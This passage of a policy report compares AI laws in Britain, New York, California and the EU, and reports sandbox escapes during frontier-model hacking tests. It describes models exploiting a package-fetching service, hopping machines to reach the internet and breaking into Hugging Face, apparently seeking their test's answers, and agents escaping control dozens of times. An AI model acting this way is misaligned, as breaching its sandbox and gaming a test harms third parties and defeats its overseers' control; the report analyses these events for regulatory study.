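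The two laws also differ in who can check compliance. British retailers can lose stock if a product doesn't comply, security researchers notice when they have nowhere to report a vulnerability, and Copper Horse publishes the names of companies that fail. A rejected job applicant in New York may not know that software was involved, let alone how the recruiter used it, so a system that relies on applicants' complaints will receive very few.

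Cost also affects whether companies comply. A contact page is cheap and brings the manufacturer free warnings about its products, while a bias audit costs more and may give a rejected candidate evidence for a lawsuit. In the earlier inequality, the British requirement has a lower c and a higher b, so more companies should follow it even with the same enforcement. Fines can also reach £10 million or more in Britain, compared with up to $1,500 per violation in New York, although violations there can add up daily.

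The two sets of figures can't show how much each of these differences contributed. The British count covers popular brands in large shops, and nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish an audit. But legal force alone evidently didn't secure compliance in New York, just as it didn't among many people who post AI videos in China.

New York could learn much more by requiring every large employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement explaining whether the law covers its tool and why. Employers could still answer wrongly, but they would have to do so in writing, and the city would know whom to ask.

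## Safety frameworks given legal force in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California has required each large AI developer to write its own safety rules and obey them, whereas the governments of Britain and New York City wrote the rules that companies there had to follow. The European Union gives developers general legal duties and offers a detailed voluntary code as one way to meet them. Officials can now enforce documents that began as promises, although neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under these laws yet.

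### A company bound to its own text

California's law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (statute reproduced in Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its risk thresholds and uses national and international standards.

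National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the other main duties. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish a safety report before releasing a new model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

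SB 53 lets each company set its own level of safety. Suppose two developers each run eight tests before a release. The first promised ten in its framework, and the second promised to test "as appropriate". Only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers would presumably advise it to rewrite the framework, which SB 53 allows. Zhu notes that a company must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

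Some pressures discourage vague drafting. A company must address every subject the statute lists, and customers, employees and outside graders may notice if it deletes a number from its framework. But the law itself gives companies little reason to make precise promises.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with the full set of duties. If a promised test costs $20 million a year and skipping it counts as one violation, the fine alone is too small to make the company run the test, even if the state is certain to find out. The pressure to run it would have to come from bad publicity or the risk that a court would count many violations.

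Legislators had considered a stronger law, but in response to opponents they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says that it wants more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

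### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

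OpenAI replied that this model did not need the safeguards. It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

The disagreement was about whether the framework contained one condition or two. If high cyber risk was enough, OpenAI broke its own rule. If the model also had to show long-range autonomy, OpenAI probably complied, but this is uncertain because the company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy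 group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The timing counts against OpenAI. It could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, as the law provides. Instead it put its interpretation in a report about one product. If companies can do that, the 30-day rule loses much of its purpose, because they could change what a framework requires without changing its text.

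Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public penalty or ruling seems to have followed. So it remains unsettled who decides what an unclear framework means. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give companies a reason to write clearly. Accepting any reasonable reading by the company would reward vagueness.

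### A breakout that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had apparently reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

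SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, the law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion makes some sense for bad behaviour that developers provoke on purpose in tests, because an office that received a report of every instance would learn little, but it does not make sense once a model has left the test and attacked another company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but accepts that the work isn't finished.

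On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general criticised OpenAI, in a letter from the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. They argued that OpenAI may have broken older laws on consumer protection and data privacy, so a state did not need an AI safety law to take part. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report problems, and stop the type of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely.

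California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

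California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, then failed to follow its own internal policies.

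According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by handing over little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

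Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The defendants' combined penalty would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $5 billion if each of a million misled customers did. A company could therefore pay far more for its public assurances under an old consumer law than under SB 53.

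SB 53 lets mistreated whistleblowers sue, but nobody else outside government. Private groups are also using the unfair competition law, under which four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. This claim is much broader than an allegation that a company broke a particular promise, and presumably harder to win.

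OpenAI also has binding duties that its rivals lack. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the most important one requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models binding duties, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by other appropriate methods. The ETSI standard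 has a similar role in British device law.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter asks for considerably more than SB 53:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for companies using the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | The company's approach to a list of subjects | Measurable risk tiers, safety margins, forecasts and named responsibilities |
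| If the risk is unacceptable | Whatever the company's framework says | The company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office sees all of it, and the public may see a summary |
| Outside testing | No general requirement | Free access for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |

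For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. That would pay for a great many tests.

The Code also leaves less room for vague drafting. Signatories must define at least one risk tier that none of their models has reached, so they have to consider more dangerous models before building them. They must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, and explain any lapse. Each company still chooses its tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. A lax company could set its limits high, but officials can read its full reasoning and object.

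Much of the Code describes what companies already said they did. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety section of a late draft with documents from over a dozen companies in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This overlap made the Code easier to sign. It also means that full compliance might change the more careful companies' conduct only a little, though less careful companies would have more to do.

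### Signing, signing in part and refusing

By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

| Position | Companies | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, IBM and others | A detailed way to show compliance, with help from a taskforce that the AI Office chairs | Officials can hold the company to each measure |
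| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | The same, for safety duties | It must find its own way to show compliance on transparency and copyright |
| Did not sign | Meta | Freedom to choose its own methods | It can't be sure in advance which methods officials will accept |

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. It faces the same maximum fine as a signatory, and officials will probably ask it more questions because they have no agreed list of measures to check. Its refusal makes most sense if it thinks it can comply more cheaply without the Code, or expects weak enforcement.

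xAI's choice is odd at first sight, because the safety chapter is long and outside experts have graded its safety work poorly. But the chapter matches a document that xAI already had, while a promise about copyright could affect what data it trains on. Signatories must also record the reasons for each change to their frameworks and give the AI Office the updated text within five business days. xAI, which publishes no account of its revisions, may have explained the later ones to officials in private, but the public can't tell.

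Mistral signed the Code but has published no safety framework. The AI Office may have one on file, or Mistral may consider that none of its models poses systemic risk. California's approach is better in this respect because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission can now demand information and access to models, order recalls and impose fines. It has mainly used the mildest of these powers. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other organisations. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected anyone in the EU.

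Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

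The investigations may face the same difficulty as SB 53, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Officials might argue that the escapes show poor risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. Legislators in both places apparently expected the main danger to come from released models, while the most serious known breakouts involved models under internal test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that would cover this gap, because auditors would also examine how a company uses its models internally and makes safety decisions.

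OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and still face this scrutiny, though signing may help them once officials examine the details. Refusing to sign has not visibly hurt Meta so far. It disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but the Commission sent its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Changes in documents and in conduct

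The laws clearly changed some documents. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It first issued the framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and had reached the fourth version by July 2026. Zhu found that the company's promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows the California law almost word for word. Anthropic lists what it changed in each version, but nobody outside the company can check the list because it has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts them.

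A separate document may just be convenient, but it could also let a company make modest promises where SB 53 applies and ambitious ones elsewhere. The case against OpenAI suggests this would protect a company only partly, because a state can use consumer law against any misleading public statement.

Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this and could even have encouraged it, because such a pledge is riskier to maintain once a state can enforce it. But Anthropic mainly blamed competition, and it already had a compliance framework for the new law, so the timing is weak evidence that legal force drove the change.

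Zhu also criticises the California and EU laws for not requiring companies to list every change when they revise their frameworks, although both require reasons for changes. Anthropic's redlines suggest that requiring such a list would be practical.

There is also little sign that the laws brought in new companies, since the number of developers with published frameworks has stayed at 12. Some developers without a framework are probably too small for the California law to cover. xAI finished its framework in the month the EU duties began, but it had already promised one at the Seoul summit.

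The best evidence of changed conduct comes from August 2026. OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). Safety frameworks are meant to produce this kind of response, and OpenAI said that tightening its security had taken "substantial engineering work". Why OpenAI paused is much less clear. Its agents had hacked another company the month before, 15 attorneys general had just told it to stop such tests, and the Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI might also have paused without this pressure, because its own framework called for strong safeguards.

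However, OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents 80 or more times. The laws evidently did not ensure that the company could contain its models, at least in the first year. Measuring the laws' effect would require internal records from before and after they applied, such as how long each company tested its models and how often it delayed a release. Signatories must keep detailed risk management records for at least ten years, so officials could eventually make such a comparison for the period since the Code began.

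### How a low legal minimum can reduce safety

A weak law might also do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give this worry a precise form. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The developer brings the system to safety level s, and the specialist then raises it to t. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for safer products, so in the simplest case the revenue equals t. If the two firms share it equally, their profits are:

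developer's profit = t/2 − s²

specialist's profit = t/2 − (t − s)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety ends up at 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. Because the developer knows the specialist must meet this minimum, it stops investing in safety, which saves it 0.0625 and costs it only 0.005 in lost revenue. The specialist then does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

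| Rule | Developer's safety level (s) | Final safety level (t) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer.

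Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, whenever the firms share revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. The minimum again backfired when it was slightly too low and applied mainly to the specialist.

The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy of regulating both firms. Safety doubles and both firms earn more. They could not achieve this with a simple promise, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by investing only 0.75. This is another Prisoners' Dilemma, and the law solves it by making both firms' promises credible.

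The theorem concerns rules that bind only the specialist, while SB 53 and the EU's safety duties bind the developer, so it does not show that these laws will backfire. In one of the paper's examples, a minimum for the developer alone slightly improved safety. The theorem is more relevant to laws about particular uses of AI, such as New York's law on hiring audits.

The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. That is plausible for a chatbot's medical errors, which a hospital supplier can test for and filter, but not for the theft of the developer's model weights or for agents that escape from the developer's own tests. No customer can fix those problems afterwards, so the developer has less opportunity to pass on the work.

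The model also assumes that safety brings in revenue. Customers may well pay for fewer errors, but they have little reason to pay for a lower risk of a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. If a type of safety earns nothing, a profit-seeking developer provides none of it without regulation, so a low required minimum would not displace any voluntary effort. The model also includes only one developer. If there were several, a specialist could threaten to switch to a safer supplier, which would limit how much work a developer could shift to the specialist.

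Finally, the regulator in the model sets a number and punishes every breach, whereas SB 53 sets no number. A developer that cares only about profit could promise what it was going to do anyway, in which case the law would leave safety unchanged. The law could still do harm in a way the model leaves out, if customers and journalists treated legal compliance as good enough and stopped asking for more. Something similar may have happened to companies that joined the chemical industry's code.

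The paper's more hopeful result may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. OpenAI at first opposed California's law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had just spent heavily on new security controls, and a stricter law would make its competitors pay for similar ones.
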